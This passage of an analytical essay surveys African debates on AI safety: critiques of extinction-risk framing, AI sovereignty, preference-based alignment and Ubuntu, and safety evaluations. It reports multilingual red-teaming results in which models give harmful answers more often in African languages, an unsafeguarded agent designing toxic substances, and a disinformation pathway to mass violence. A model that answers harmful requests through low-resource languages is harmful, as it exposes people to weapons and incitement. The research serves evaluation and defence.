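Gebru calls the outlook "a secular religion" that suits billionaires, because they can follow it by trying to save humanity from a future catastrophe, without giving up their wealth or ceasing to exploit workers. As a personal example of the attitude she objects to, she says that Google fired her for raising concerns about language models, and that when CNN asked Hinton about those concerns, he called them minuscule compared with his own.

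In a 2024 paper, summarised in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock through selective breeding, and Torres says that some of them went on to develop transhumanism, with the aim of surpassing humanity altogether. Gebru and Torres claim that racism, classism and other discriminatory attitudes from that tradition remain widespread among people who want to build AGI, and accuse these people of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

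*The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, replies that Torres may really be objecting to analytic moral philosophy. Torres criticises an argument that it is better for one person to suffer torture than for an unimaginable number of people to get dust in their eyes. Philosophers routinely discuss repugnant cases like this, so discussing them is not a sign of a dangerous ideology. This fairly answers the complaint about cold reasoning, but it does not address the history of eugenics or the money.

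A bigger weakness is that many people who fear advanced AI are not longtermists. Gebru herself says that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did not come from these movements. She attributes their change of mind to people around them, such as Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI. That is a guess, and they may have changed their minds because they saw what the models could do. A person can also ignore the 10⁵⁸ future people and still fear extinction, because it would kill everyone alive today, including about 1.5 billion Africans.

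### The wider sense of "existential"

Other critics keep the idea of existential risk but dispute what it covers. In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, Aditya Singh and Daniel Vale argue that ordinary AI harms can already be existential for some societies. The AI Now Institute published their essay in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT, when Singh was a doctoral student in Edinburgh and Vale was at Leiden University in the Netherlands.

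Singh and Vale's reasoning starts from vulnerability. The damage an event does depends partly on how exposed people are and how well they can cope. A drought that raises food prices in one country may cause famine in another. They argue that AI could similarly bring a poor society to an "existentially adverse outcome" without any superintelligence.

Singh and Vale give military, economic and environmental examples of AI risks. UN experts had reported that autonomous weapons were used against retreating forces in Libya. Chatbots were taking over call-centre work in places such as the Philippines, where societies may lack the safety nets to absorb the loss. Countries with underfunded environmental agencies would suffer most from mining and electronic waste. They claim that such risks are of "equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to the ones that writers on superintelligence predict.

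Orembo also calls deployment risks existential, because of their "slow violence", meaning harm that builds up gradually. A market trader who is refused credit, and later welfare, may lose her livelihood without any event dramatic enough to make the news.

Singh and Vale's argument about vulnerability corrects a mistake in how people look for existential risks, but it does not require a new definition. A series of ordinary failures could in principle ruin civilisation as thoroughly as one sudden blow, and researchers who study only superintelligence would miss it. However, when Singh and Vale apply the word "existential" to a single population, they change the subject from humanity to one society. The word can be used this way, and people often call rising seas an existential threat to low-lying island states, but a danger to one society is still not as large as a danger to all of them. Libyans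 as a people have survived the weapons in the essay's example, however terrible the deaths were.

Singh and Vale have a better argument that does concern humanity as a whole. They criticise the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of existential risk, but that account includes a future in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". They think a world with advanced AI, ecological collapse and widespread misery in the South should qualify.

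Present misery might count as existential in Bostrom's sense, but only if it could never be put right. This conflicts with the critics' case for putting present harms first, because they argue that these harms deserve priority partly because people can remedy them. If a government could end unfair credit scoring with a new law, that harm is not existential. To call a harm existential, the critics would have to show that it will become permanent unless someone acts soon. The disappearance of a language or a surveillance system that no later government could dismantle might be examples.

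Unequal vulnerability also gives Africans more reason to worry about frontier AI. A country with few hospitals and weak cyber-defences would probably suffer more than a rich country from an engineered pandemic or an automated cyberattack. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* urges governments not to leave the subject to others. Its lead author, Cecil Abungu, is a doctoral student at Cambridge with a post at the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

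### Motive and priority

The best objection to the critics is that showing someone's motive for making a claim does not show that the claim is false. Flood insurers profit from fear of floods, but homeowners should still check their flood risk. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, add that taking catastrophe seriously is no reason to stop talking about present harms. Both can be real, and governments routinely deal with current and possible disasters.

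Some people who have campaigned alongside Gebru agree. VentureBeat reported that she and researchers from Google DeepMind signed a separate statement on AI harms. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser who shared the statement, quoted a policy group she belongs to, which thought that both present harms and uncertain future hazards "warrant urgent attention".

The critics reply that attention and money are limited. The Undark writer accepts that people can work on both in theory, but says that in practice each choice means giving something up. The extinction statement's signatories seemed to recognise this, since they called for their concern to be a "priority". People dispute the evidence on whether fear of extinction has taken attention from present harms.

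The companies' motives also matter when outsiders cannot check their claims. Orembo notes that AI safety institutes depend on voluntary arrangements with the companies for access to their models. Most African researchers have no such access. Anyone who has to rely on a company's word should ask what the company gains from the claim. A company's interest in a claim is a reason to give its testimony less weight, but not to discount evidence that independent researchers collect.

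A narrower version of the critics' case therefore survives the objection. A person can take extinction seriously and still insist that companies with a financial stake should not decide how much money goes to preventing it. This argument doesn't depend on TESCREAL or on extinction being conjecture. To show that present harms should come first, though, the critics would also have to compare how much suffering each kind of work could prevent, which they have not done. Longtermists offer such comparisons, but base them on numbers that nobody can verify.

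### Researchers on the continent

Gebru makes her case from the United States, and it is hard to tell how many of the Indaba's members share it. Her closest link to them is Nyalleng Moorosi, a senior researcher at DAIR. CDAC Network's *Nyalleng Moorosi* describes her as a founding member of the Indaba who previously worked at South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research and at Google's African laboratory. She studies how to build models around people whom others treat as peripheral. Her research fits the case for putting present harms first, but two brief searches turned up no statement by her on extinction risk, though she may have discussed it elsewhere.

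Abeba Birhane is an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist who works in Ireland. According to Project Syndicate's *Abeba Birhane*, she is a senior fellow in trustworthy AI at the Mozilla Foundation and sits on a body that advises the UN Secretary-General. Neither post indicates what she thinks of extinction risk or whether she supports Gebru's argument.

At least one practitioner on the continent has joined a public discussion explicitly about AI safety. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) describes a webinar with three governance scholars and Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI, a Ghanaian company that develops medical AI. The discussion was broader than extinction or present harms alone, and included how weak cybersecurity and poor data literacy leave people exposed.

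Pelonomi Moiloa has been clearer about her own priority. She runs Lelapa AI, an African language-technology company whose team includes Marivate and Jade Abbott, a co-founder of Masakhane. According to Omoro, Moiloa asked the audience at a UN-backed summit in 2024 to raise their hands if they had ever changed their voice or accent so that a machine would understand them. She said this was a minor inconvenience for many people, but that language technology excludes countless others. Her answer, in a speech titled "Organizing African Talent to Move Humanity Forward", was for Africans to build the technology themselves. The speech is evidence of what she finds urgent, but it does not commit her or her colleagues to Gebru's view of extinction or of the people who warn about it.

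## The case for building and controlling African AI first

Moiloa's view that Africans should build AI themselves has wide support at the Indaba. Its supporters want to settle first who builds, owns and steers AI systems. They seldom argue that the Northern safety agenda is wrong.

### The 2026 theme

The Deep Learning Indaba chose "Sovereign Intelligence: Africa's Path in a Frontier AI World" as its 2026 theme. That March, Chris Emezue (2026) wrote on behalf of the workshop organisers in *Call for Workshops and Sessions at the 2026 Deep Learning Indaba* that "as the world races toward AGI, we turn our focus to Sovereign Intelligence". They used the term to mean AI sovereignty, and also that Africans should understand the systems and choose their own scientific direction.

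The organisers treat the race as a fact and don't say whether it is dangerous. A Northern safety researcher describing the same race would probably have asked for it to be slower or safer. Reviewers still accepted a red-teaming workshop under the theme, so it did not exclude safety work. In *The Deep Learning Indaba is, and always will be, its people*, Marivate lists AI safety and "compute sovereignty" (control over the machines that train and run models) among the subjects people discussed in Lagos. He took the range of subjects as a sign that Africans were defining the questions that matter to them.

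In practice, sovereign AI mostly means small systems that their users control. In a 2026 tutorial, David Agbolade taught undergraduates to build an AI griot, a storyteller that remembers a folktale from one session to the next. It runs on small open models, and no data leaves the user's machine. Data Science Nigeria has also built a chatbot, UpGPT, that lets a village health centre look up symptoms without an internet connection or a foreign company's servers. Olubayo Adekanmbi, Data Science Nigeria's chief executive, says "Ownership is power" in TechCabal's *AI for African contexts will define next decade of digital revolution* (2025). He compares AI to oil, which African countries exported raw and bought back refined. Alex Tsado, the founder of Alliance4AI, told the same outlet that Africa cannot copy the United States, which he said was spending $500 billion on data centres and chips.

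Some people who want present harms to come first also hold this view. Nyalleng Moorosi of DAIR told a reporter at the 2025 Indaba that she dreams of African industries using AI products developed in Africa (t3n, *Besuch auf einer der größten KI-Veranstaltungen Afrikas*). She also wanted national AI strategies to include workers' rights and protection against exploitation. In *Deep Learning Indaba 2026 Reflection*, Moyahabo Rabothata (2026), a PhD student, reported a keynote speaker's argument that a few powerful organisations increasingly shape the field. Rabothata names the speaker as Melanie Mitchell, but Marivate, who also gave a keynote, names Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the reply to the pause letter.

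### What sovereignty would cover

Hellina Hailu Nigatu, who researches gender bias in translation, gives the fullest account of what Indaba members mean by sovereignty. She helped organise a workshop in Lagos on what, if anything, is distinctively African about African AI. In *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape* (2026), she reports that current approaches to sovereignty mainly target data, while the problems run through the whole process of making and using AI, including computing infrastructure, knowledge production, policy, funding and the economic return to local communities.

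Building African AI could start with data, because Africans already own a lot of it. Idris Abdulmumin's *Deep Learning Indaba 2026 Reflection* (2026) describes another workshop, on sovereign African language technology, where panellists discussed the archives of African media organisations. One organisation in Kano, in northern Nigeria, holds more than 16 terabytes from five years of work. The participants wanted a way for researchers to use such archives ethically, and a separate panel discussed consent and licences. Suppose the Kano organisation keeps its rights, but a researcher uses a European grant to process the recordings on an American cloud service. The organisation would have data sovereignty, but most of the other items on Nigatu's list would still be under foreign control.

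Nigatu's participants disagreed about how to change this. Some favoured private investment and rapid growth, others slow growth led by communities. The debate centred on China and India, which seemed to have escaped the influence of their colonial past in technology. Participants pointed out that governments there had invested in AI, at times without regard for harm to people or the environment. Some asked for "grace" for African developers and said they should build on community values and stop comparing themselves with others. There was also a call for African businesses and investors to replace Western funders.

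Participants who want slow growth and signatories of the pause letter both object to speed, but the participants fear that communities will lose control of AI, while the signatories fear that everyone will. Supporters of fast growth would find it harder to persuade safety researchers, because they would add competitors to a race that many in the safety field already think is too fast.

Replacing Western funders would be difficult. In October 2026 the Nigeria AI Collective held a conference in Abuja with digital sovereignty as one of its priorities. The Collective's supporters include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, both American. MacArthur also funds Nigatu's laboratory in Dublin.

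The workshop also produced three groups of African values: relationality, cultural expression and communalism. Nigatu concludes that adding African languages to a large data collection is "borderline theatrical" if it is the only form of inclusion. She also objects to Western standards for what counts as good data. Emezue's African AI Atlas project found 7.5 times more African data by searching beyond the usual repositories. The University of Cape Town's *Making African AI Visible* gives the example of a resource that conventional search tools cannot find because its owners keep it in Google Sheets.

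Nigatu's post is an organiser's summary of one workshop and of her conversations during the week. She doesn't say how many people supported each theme, so it would be wrong to treat the three values as the Indaba's position, but they are a starting point for asking what an African approach to alignment would look like.

### *Decolonial AI* and Northern priorities

The complaint that Northern institutions set the terms is older than the extinction statement. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac apply to AI the idea of coloniality, the patterns of colonial power that outlast colonial rule. Mohamed co-founded the Indaba. He and Isaac worked at DeepMind in London and Png at Oxford, and all three wrote in a personal capacity.

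Among safety documents, Mohamed and colleagues mainly criticise the Asilomar principles of 2017, an early set of guidelines that the Future of Life Institute hosts on its website. They say the guidelines focused on autonomous weapons and the safety of AGI. They call both "critical issues", but object that the drafters did not recognise that conflict zones in developing countries feel the risks to peace and security first. They also say the drafters did not separate social safety from technical safety, or ask whose values the principles represented and why some societies get more of the benefits and others more of the risks.

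Mohamed and colleagues then ask the same question about technical safety research. They describe misalignment as a mismatch between a system's "ideal" and "revealed" specifications. For example, a company may want a filter that removes hate speech but get one that removes harmless posts in Black American vernacular. Better engineering can close that gap, but someone still has to decide what counts as hateful. They therefore want researchers to discuss social and technical safety together.

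Mohamed and colleagues see the same imbalance in how the world responds to harm. Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, developed its tools during elections in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data protection law was weaker there than in Britain. They ask why the firm's work became an international concern only after it began to affect Western democracies.

In the paper, Mohamed, a founder of the Indaba, was asking safety researchers "whose values?" three years before most governments took up the subject. The paper does not reject work on catastrophic risk. Because it predates ChatGPT and the pause letter, it cannot show what he thinks of the dispute that followed.

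### Aligned to whose values?

The question has a precise technical meaning. In the usual method of alignment, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A program learns to give each answer a score, *r*, such that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Developers then train the model to produce answers with high scores. Suppose 95 of 100 raters prefer A, and the other five, the only ones from Ghana, prefer B. The formula fits the data best when A's score exceeds B's by ln(95/5), or about 2.9. If the program has no information about who is asking, the model will learn to favour A. Because the raters are pooled, people in Ghana will usually get the answer that all the Ghanaian raters rejected, even though the mathematics is correct.

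One remedy is to recruit more Ghanaian raters or learn separate scores for different places, which would change whose preferences count without requiring a new theory of ethics.

Applying ubuntu to alignment would be a deeper change, because it would alter what the raters judge. Ubuntu is a southern African ethic, often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other people, in which conduct is judged largely by its effect on relationships. The Deep Learning Indaba's organisers already use the word for their volunteers' generosity in the *DLI Impact Report 2025* (2026). *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), which is about relational ethics in general and is not known to be an African work, argues that preference training cannot represent such an ethic at all. Comparing two replies can capture a preference, which is what a user would choose if asked, but not an obligation, which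 grows out of a relationship over time.

Mental health advice is a good example. *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) describes an assistant that combines cognitive behavioural therapy with Ubuntu. A standard technique in that therapy is planning activities that may lift a patient's mood, and the assistant consistently suggested social contact, spiritual practice and community life. If a student in Harare said she had stopped leaving her room, a conventional chatbot might suggest exercise and a diary, while an Ubuntu-guided one might suggest visiting an aunt or going back to her choir. To train an Ubuntu-guided chatbot, developers could have raters read a month of her conversations and judge whether her ties to other people had grown stronger, instead of asking which of two replies she liked better.

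That example also suggests the claim about preference training is too strong, because raters can in principle compare two whole conversations as easily as two replies. In practice each judgement would take far longer, so there would be fewer of them. There is also a moral difficulty, because advice to restore the relationship could hurt the student if her aunt is the reason she stays in her room. A defender of Ubuntu can answer that an abusive relationship is not worth restoring, but then the developers must teach the model to recognise abusive relationships and to take the student's word for it.

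Values also differ within Africa. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tests eight models on the culture of the Igbo, who live mainly in south-eastern Nigeria. The researchers warn that a model can write fluent Igbo while following Western norms or "pan-African stereotypes". An Igbo speaker might find a chatbot trained on a southern African ethic nearly as foreign as one trained in California.

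A more modest approach is to leave the main model alone and let local people write the rules for a guardian model, a second model that checks conversations and flags violations. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested how well this works in ten African languages. They began with difficult questions written by some of 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules suited to the country and subject. Two other models wrote conversations that followed or broke the rules, and the team used Google Translate to put everything into the African languages. They then tested how well 15 models spotted the violations. The results below are F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a model misses violations or flags harmless conversations.

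| Model | All in English | Conversation in an African language, rules in English | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

Fourteen of the 15 models did worse when everything was in an African language than when everything was in English. The exception, PolyGuard, did poorly throughout. Eleven models did better when the rules stayed in English, so a community that writes its rules in its own language may get weaker protection. Bad translation may explain some of that loss. Native speakers checked only 20 items in each of four languages, and the team dropped an eleventh language, Tumbuka, because its translations were poor.

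The name *UbuntuGuard* suggests more African control than the method provides. The questions came from a Google initiative, and four of the seven authors list only American or German universities. The experts supplied the problems, but an American model wrote the rules that were supposed to express their values. In a fully sovereign version, the experts would write the rules too, which would be slower and more expensive.

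Michael Jidael, a Nigerian alignment researcher who runs a company called Nexenda, wants African thought to shape the design of the main model. In The African Innovators Series interview *Michael Jidael and the Geography of AI Alignment*, he says Ubuntu and African traditions of government by council led his team to a system in which several expert components deliberate before it answers. He says "Inclusion means you are in the room," while agency means shaping what happens there. He also claims to have formal safety theorems developed with AGI in mind. These are a founder's claims about his own product, and he acknowledges that alignment researchers already study something similar called multi-agent oversight. A fair test would compare his design with an ordinary model of the same size and check whether the components catch each other's errors or merely repeat them.

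### Conflicts with safety policy

The sovereignty position could clash with several policies that people in the safety field have proposed. The clash is mostly potential so far, because the Indaba has made no known statement against a particular limit on frontier AI.

Open weights are the most likely cause of conflict. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run, study and change the model without the developer's permission. Agbolade's griot depends on open-weight models, as did a 2026 session on running Google's Gemma on phones. Sovereign developers like the independence that open weights give them, but the same independence worries safety researchers, because a user can remove the safeguards and the company cannot take the model back. A rule that covered only the most capable models would not affect the griot, but it would keep African developers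 dependent on foreign companies for anything stronger.

The same problem arises with distillation, in which developers train a small model on a large one's answers. *Knowledge Governance and Just AI* argues that African developers need to be free to use distillation and reverse engineering to make smaller models for African conditions. A safety regulator might want to restrict both, since a copy can keep a large model's dangerous knowledge but lose its refusals.

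Limits on large-scale training matter less at present. In October 2026 Nigeria's communications minister, Bosun Tijani, proposed that African countries pool their computing power for perhaps 48 hours at a time for research no single country could manage, according to iAfrica's *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa’s Compute for Large-Scale AI Work* (2026). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A modern AI chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would complete about 7 × 10¹⁹ in 48 hours, so a pool would need roughly 145,000 such chips to reach the European threshold in one session. African researchers have nowhere near that many, so a limit at this level would not affect them for some time. A permanent limit would still let the companies that had already trained larger models keep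 their lead.

Some advocates of sovereignty would accept a limit on scaling. The organisers of a debate on AI sovereignty at the Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study (STIAS) in South Africa criticised the "logic of infinite scaling" behind today's energy-intensive models. They could support the same restriction as the signatories of the pause letter, though their concerns include energy and justice as well as control.

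Licensing would probably divide people more. If a government required a licence to train or release a powerful model, a large company could hire lawyers and testers, but a start-up in Accra might give up. African developers already have trouble with the licences that companies attach to their models. In *The Tensions of Pursuing African Excellence in Innovation*, Victoria Chasi (2026) warns developers who take a model licensed for non-commercial use, add a few layers and release it on looser terms not to be surprised if the company that trained the original comes after their data. Chasi, who founded a technology company and trained in law and public administration, published the warning in the Indaba's newsletter.

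On other matters, sovereignty and safety support each other. A university that runs a model on its own machines can test it without the voluntary access that AI safety institutes depend on. Researchers who own good Hausa data can look for failures that a laboratory in London would miss. A clinic with its own system keeps working if a foreign company raises its prices or withdraws its product. The gain is smaller if all the local systems are built on the same foreign open model, because they may all inherit the same fault.

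### Unsafe systems under African control

The obvious objection is that local ownership does not make a system safe. A Nigerian company can release a biased model, and an African government can spy on its citizens with local software. Mohamed and colleagues include Kenya's national biometric identity system, Huduma Namba, among the technologies that have raised human rights concerns. In the UbuntuGuard results, the open models that African developers are likely to build on are also worse at spotting violations in African languages.

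People inside the Indaba have made this objection too. In *The future of AI in Africa, built by Africans, that benefits Africans*, Abeba Birhane (2024), writing as chair of the Indaba's awards programme, said that the community must deal with harms as well as benefits "that may actually never come". She added that African communities tend to suffer most when AI fails. Chasi asks whether those calling for sovereignty have the "ethics and accountability structures" to go with it.

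The best reply is that local control makes faults easier to correct. A developer with an office in Nairobi could not claim, as Meta has, that it cannot be sued in Kenya, and would be more likely to hear from the people it had harmed. But this works only if the courts are independent and the owner is not also the regulator. When a government builds a surveillance system, local ownership may leave citizens with nobody to appeal to. Advocates of community control can answer this objection by demanding protection from their own governments as well as from foreign companies, but advocates of national control cannot.

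Even well-governed local systems would do little to protect Africans if a foreign company built a frontier model and lost control of it. Jidael starts from the same concern about power and concludes that Africans should work on aligning frontier systems now, because the people with the least say over these systems may suffer most if the systems fail.

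## The case for redefining AI safety around African conditions

African ownership offers little protection when a foreign frontier model fails, so some researchers want to change how people test such models and what they test for. They keep the word "safety" and much of the Northern method, but start from African elections, clinics and power grids.

Most of the case comes from two papers. Segun and colleagues published a policy white paper in August 2025. Most of its 25 authors study governance, although a few are engineers or computer scientists. In February 2026, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues published *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, which sets out a method for finding the worst risks. Five of its nine authors work at the ILINA Program, a research group, and several belong to the University of Cape Town's African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. Cecil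 Abungu, Stephanie Kasaon and the Cape Town mathematician Jonathan Shock worked on both papers, so the two are not independent.

### The white paper's definition

Segun and colleagues treat AI safety as a socio-technical subject that studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. They are concerned with significant threats to the security of humanity and the environment. In another passage, they limit the field to frontier models and include existential risks alongside ethical, economic and environmental ones.

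They sort the risks into the three categories of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio:

- Malicious use is deliberate harm. During Kenya's 2022 elections, bots and AI-altered audio spread false stories. OpenAI also banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments about Ghana's presidential election.
- Malfunction is harm from technical faults, such as a diagnostic tool that is unreliable because its developers trained it on European and American data, or that stops during a power cut.
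- Systemic risks come from the wider effects of AI on society. The examples include the loss of call-centre jobs and the electronic waste that ends up at Agbogbloshie, a dump in Accra that receives an estimated 15,000 tons.

Many of their examples have little to do with frontier AI. Activists in Zimbabwe fear that the state will misuse facial recognition cameras in Bulawayo, but such cameras do not need a frontier model. The Nigerian government's request for access to Twitter so that it could delete posts hardly involves AI. The passage headed "Loss of control" is about extremists who might hijack military technology, whereas in the Northern agenda the term usually means an AI system that people can no longer stop. The definition includes existential risk, but the survey of African risks has no section on it.

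The white paper's broad definition of safety was useful at the September 2025 webinar on the paper, which Research ICT Africa described, because it covered both justice and biological weapons. Scott Timcke, who co-wrote the paper, told the audience that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some." Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI had prompted an AI agent called Moremi Bio, without safeguards, to design toxic substances, and he warned that people were not taking the danger of biological weapons seriously enough.

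### The 26.8% figure

According to Segun and colleagues, only 26.8% of the African countries measured (11 of 41) showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries published by the lead authors' own institute, the Global Center on AI Governance. A country counted as active if the survey found evidence of a government framework, a government action or an initiative by a non-state actor.

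A country could therefore count even if its government had done nothing. Thirty countries still fell short of this low standard. Kenya was the only African country with evidence of all three kinds, and part of its evidence was a passage in a digital masterplan calling for a future AI plan.

The figure is also old. The index uses data collected between November 2021 and November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, so it misses South Africa's draft AI policy framework and the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, both from 2024. The 26.8% shows where African countries stood before the Northern safety agenda reached most governments, and can't show how they have responded since.

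### The five-point plan

Segun and colleagues propose that African governments and institutions do five things:

1. Base AI governance on human rights, especially those of the people most exposed to AI's social and economic harms.
2. Establish an African AI safety institute.
3. Teach the public about AI through schools, online courses and media campaigns.
4. Build an early warning system for AI-driven threats, with tests in more than 25 African languages.
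5. Hold an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, for at least ten years.

None of these would slow the development of frontier AI. The forum could help African countries bargain with technology companies as a group, which might get them better security than each could obtain alone.

The early warning system is the proposal closest to what Indaba members already do. It would scan social media, messaging services and radio for fake images and inflammatory stories, including those in languages such as Oromo that companies monitor poorly. It would need speech recognition, translation and text classification for African languages. Journalists and community peacebuilders would receive the warnings and try to calm a dispute before it turned violent.

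However, software that can find incitement in people's messages can also find dissent. The same white paper warns that many African leaders have no record of tolerating opposition, yet it lists "authorities" among those who would act on the software's alerts and sets no limits on what they could see. A government could improve its surveillance by adopting the fourth proposal and ignoring the first.

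### Portability

Ireri and colleagues begin with a narrower problem. Developers use safety evaluations to decide whether to release a model, and regulators increasingly rely on them, but a result from one place may be wrong in another. They explain this "portability challenge" with two borrowed terms. The "framing trap" is examining a model's answers while ignoring the people and equipment around it, and the "portability trap" is assuming that what works in one society will work elsewhere.

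Healthcare is the main example. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million project to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives for every 1,000 people, below the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal coverage.

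Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one consultation out of 1,000. In a well-staffed hospital where doctors catch 95% of these errors, one patient in 20,000 receives the bad advice. In a clinic where a single nurse with a long queue catches half of them, one in 2,000 does. Patients in the clinic are ten times as likely to receive dangerous advice, but an evaluator who measured only the model's answers would report the same result for both places.

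No published test has measured that kind of difference for severe harm. Most of the evidence on portability is about language, and the results vary a lot. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with harmful requests. It gave unsafe answers to none of the 75 requests in English and 35 of the 375 in five other languages, including eight of 75 in Swahili. With only 75 English requests, the true rate of unsafe answers in English could be as high as about 4%. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), Vij, Chua and colleagues report a joint exercise in which Kenya and other members of the international network of AI safety institutes tested two open models. Results in other languages, including Swahili, stayed within about 10 to 15% of those in English. *LSR* (2026) found a much wider gap, with models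 refusing about 90% of harmful requests in English and between 35% and 55% in four West African languages.

The most detailed evidence comes from machine learning researchers, many of them members of Masakhane, on the continent and in the diaspora. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, used Grok 3, a language model from xAI, to generate safe and harmful requests about local situations in African countries. They put the requests into ten African languages with Google Translate and had native speakers check and correct the results. Then they asked another AI model to grade how well each system handled the risk. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

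| Model | African languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 |

The gap is small for the two commercial models and large for the open ones, which African developers are more likely to build on. This is awkward for Ireri and colleagues' argument, which is about frontier AI. The result warrants some caution because the grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from the same company as the top-scoring model.

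Azime and colleagues also found that some models that seemed to refuse harmful requests had actually produced garbled or incomplete text. A model that cannot write Wolof is of little use to a criminal who asks for help in Wolof. This protection will disappear as developers improve their models' African languages, so they will need to improve the safeguards as well.

### The threshold for severe risk

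Ireri and colleagues define a severe AI risk as a material risk that frontier AI will kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause a loss equal to 5% of a country's GDP.

They based their death threshold on recent violence in Africa. Boko Haram reportedly killed between 150 and 2,000 people in the Nigerian town of Baga within five days, and the crisis after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election is thought to have killed at least 3,000 in five months. Their main threshold is thousands of casualties over months, but they also accept hundreds within weeks.

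The economic threshold is a response to company policies. Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both refer to damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's annual output but roughly 150% of Kenya's. If companies look only for losses of that size, they could miss a disaster that ruins an African economy.

In a hypothetical country with a GDP of $40 billion, the African definition's threshold of 5% of GDP is $2 billion. Attackers use a frontier model to shut down the country's ports and mobile payment network, and it loses $3 billion. This is 7.5% of GDP, so it counts as severe under the African definition. It is only 1.5% of a $200 billion loss, so it would fall far below the companies' economic threshold.

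A loss of $3 billion would exceed the $1 billion threshold in both California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act. Ireri and colleagues cite both laws, so their complaint that existing thresholds ignore smaller economies applies much more strongly to the companies than to these legislators. The complaint still has some force against California's law, which covers only damage to property or its loss, so $3 billion in missed trade and wages might not count.

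The 5% rule is stricter than California's figure only for countries with a GDP below $20 billion, which include many African countries. The threshold would be about $41 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, the smallest African economy, and $6.5 billion for Kenya. A $3 billion loss in Kenya would therefore be severe by California's figure but not by the 5% rule, which was designed for Africa. Britain's threshold would be $180 billion, close to what the companies already use. Evaluators could avoid this problem by applying the percentage or the fixed sum, whichever is lower.

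### From model to massacre

Ireri and colleagues describe risk as the combination of a hazard, which is the source of danger, a vulnerability, which is a weakness that lets the hazard do damage, and exposure, which is where the two meet. Their example is the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955. The campaign used much the same strategy everywhere and succeeded in many regions, but it failed in Africa. The hazard was the same, but African public health systems were weaker and many more people lived in places with both malaria and poor services.

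A risk also has to pass two tests before it counts as severe. The first, amplification, requires that the harm would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI. Suppose a militia would have killed 300 people over several months, but kills 2,500 with the help of a frontier model. This case passes because the toll reached the thousands only because of AI. If the militia would have killed 2,000 people anyway, the case fails, even if AI raised the toll.

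The second is suddenness, meaning that the harm arrives too fast for people and governments to cope in the ordinary way. A thousand deaths over a decade would not qualify, nor would the gradual harms that Orembo calls "slow violence". Ireri and colleagues regard such harms as societal impacts that need other methods.

One of the pathways they outline leads from a frontier model to people who may never have used the internet. With some details filled in, it goes like this:

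1. In a country with ethnic tension, an armed faction asks a frontier model for stories that will make one group fear another. The model writes hundreds of versions in local languages.
2. The faction passes them to radio presenters and sends them out by text message. Listeners repeat them to their neighbours.
3. Few of these people can go online to check the stories, and no local organisation does it for them.
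4. The rumours spread faster than officials can answer them. Fighting breaks out and thousands of people die.

The hazard is a faction with a capable model, the vulnerability is the lack of fact-checking and of a state that can respond, and the exposure is the audience. An ordinary safety evaluation would test only whether the model agrees to write the stories. A company that studied harm to its own users would miss the victims, because they never used its product.

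This pathway does not easily pass the amplification test, because broadcasters in Rwanda incited genocide in 1994 without any AI. To show that a frontier model was necessary, researchers would need evidence that it removed a real obstacle, for instance that the faction had lacked people who could write in the right languages, or that stories written for each district persuaded many more listeners.

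Ireri and colleagues suggest several methods for threat modelling, the search for such pathways, and match them to conditions common in African countries.

| Method | How it works | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Look at how similar events turned out, then adjust for what is new about AI | Organisations with little money |
| Scenario planning | Imagine several futures and check whether a policy would work in each | Little money, or poor internet access |
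| Structured expert elicitation | Ask experts for probabilities, and give more weight to those who do well on test questions | Places with few technical experts |
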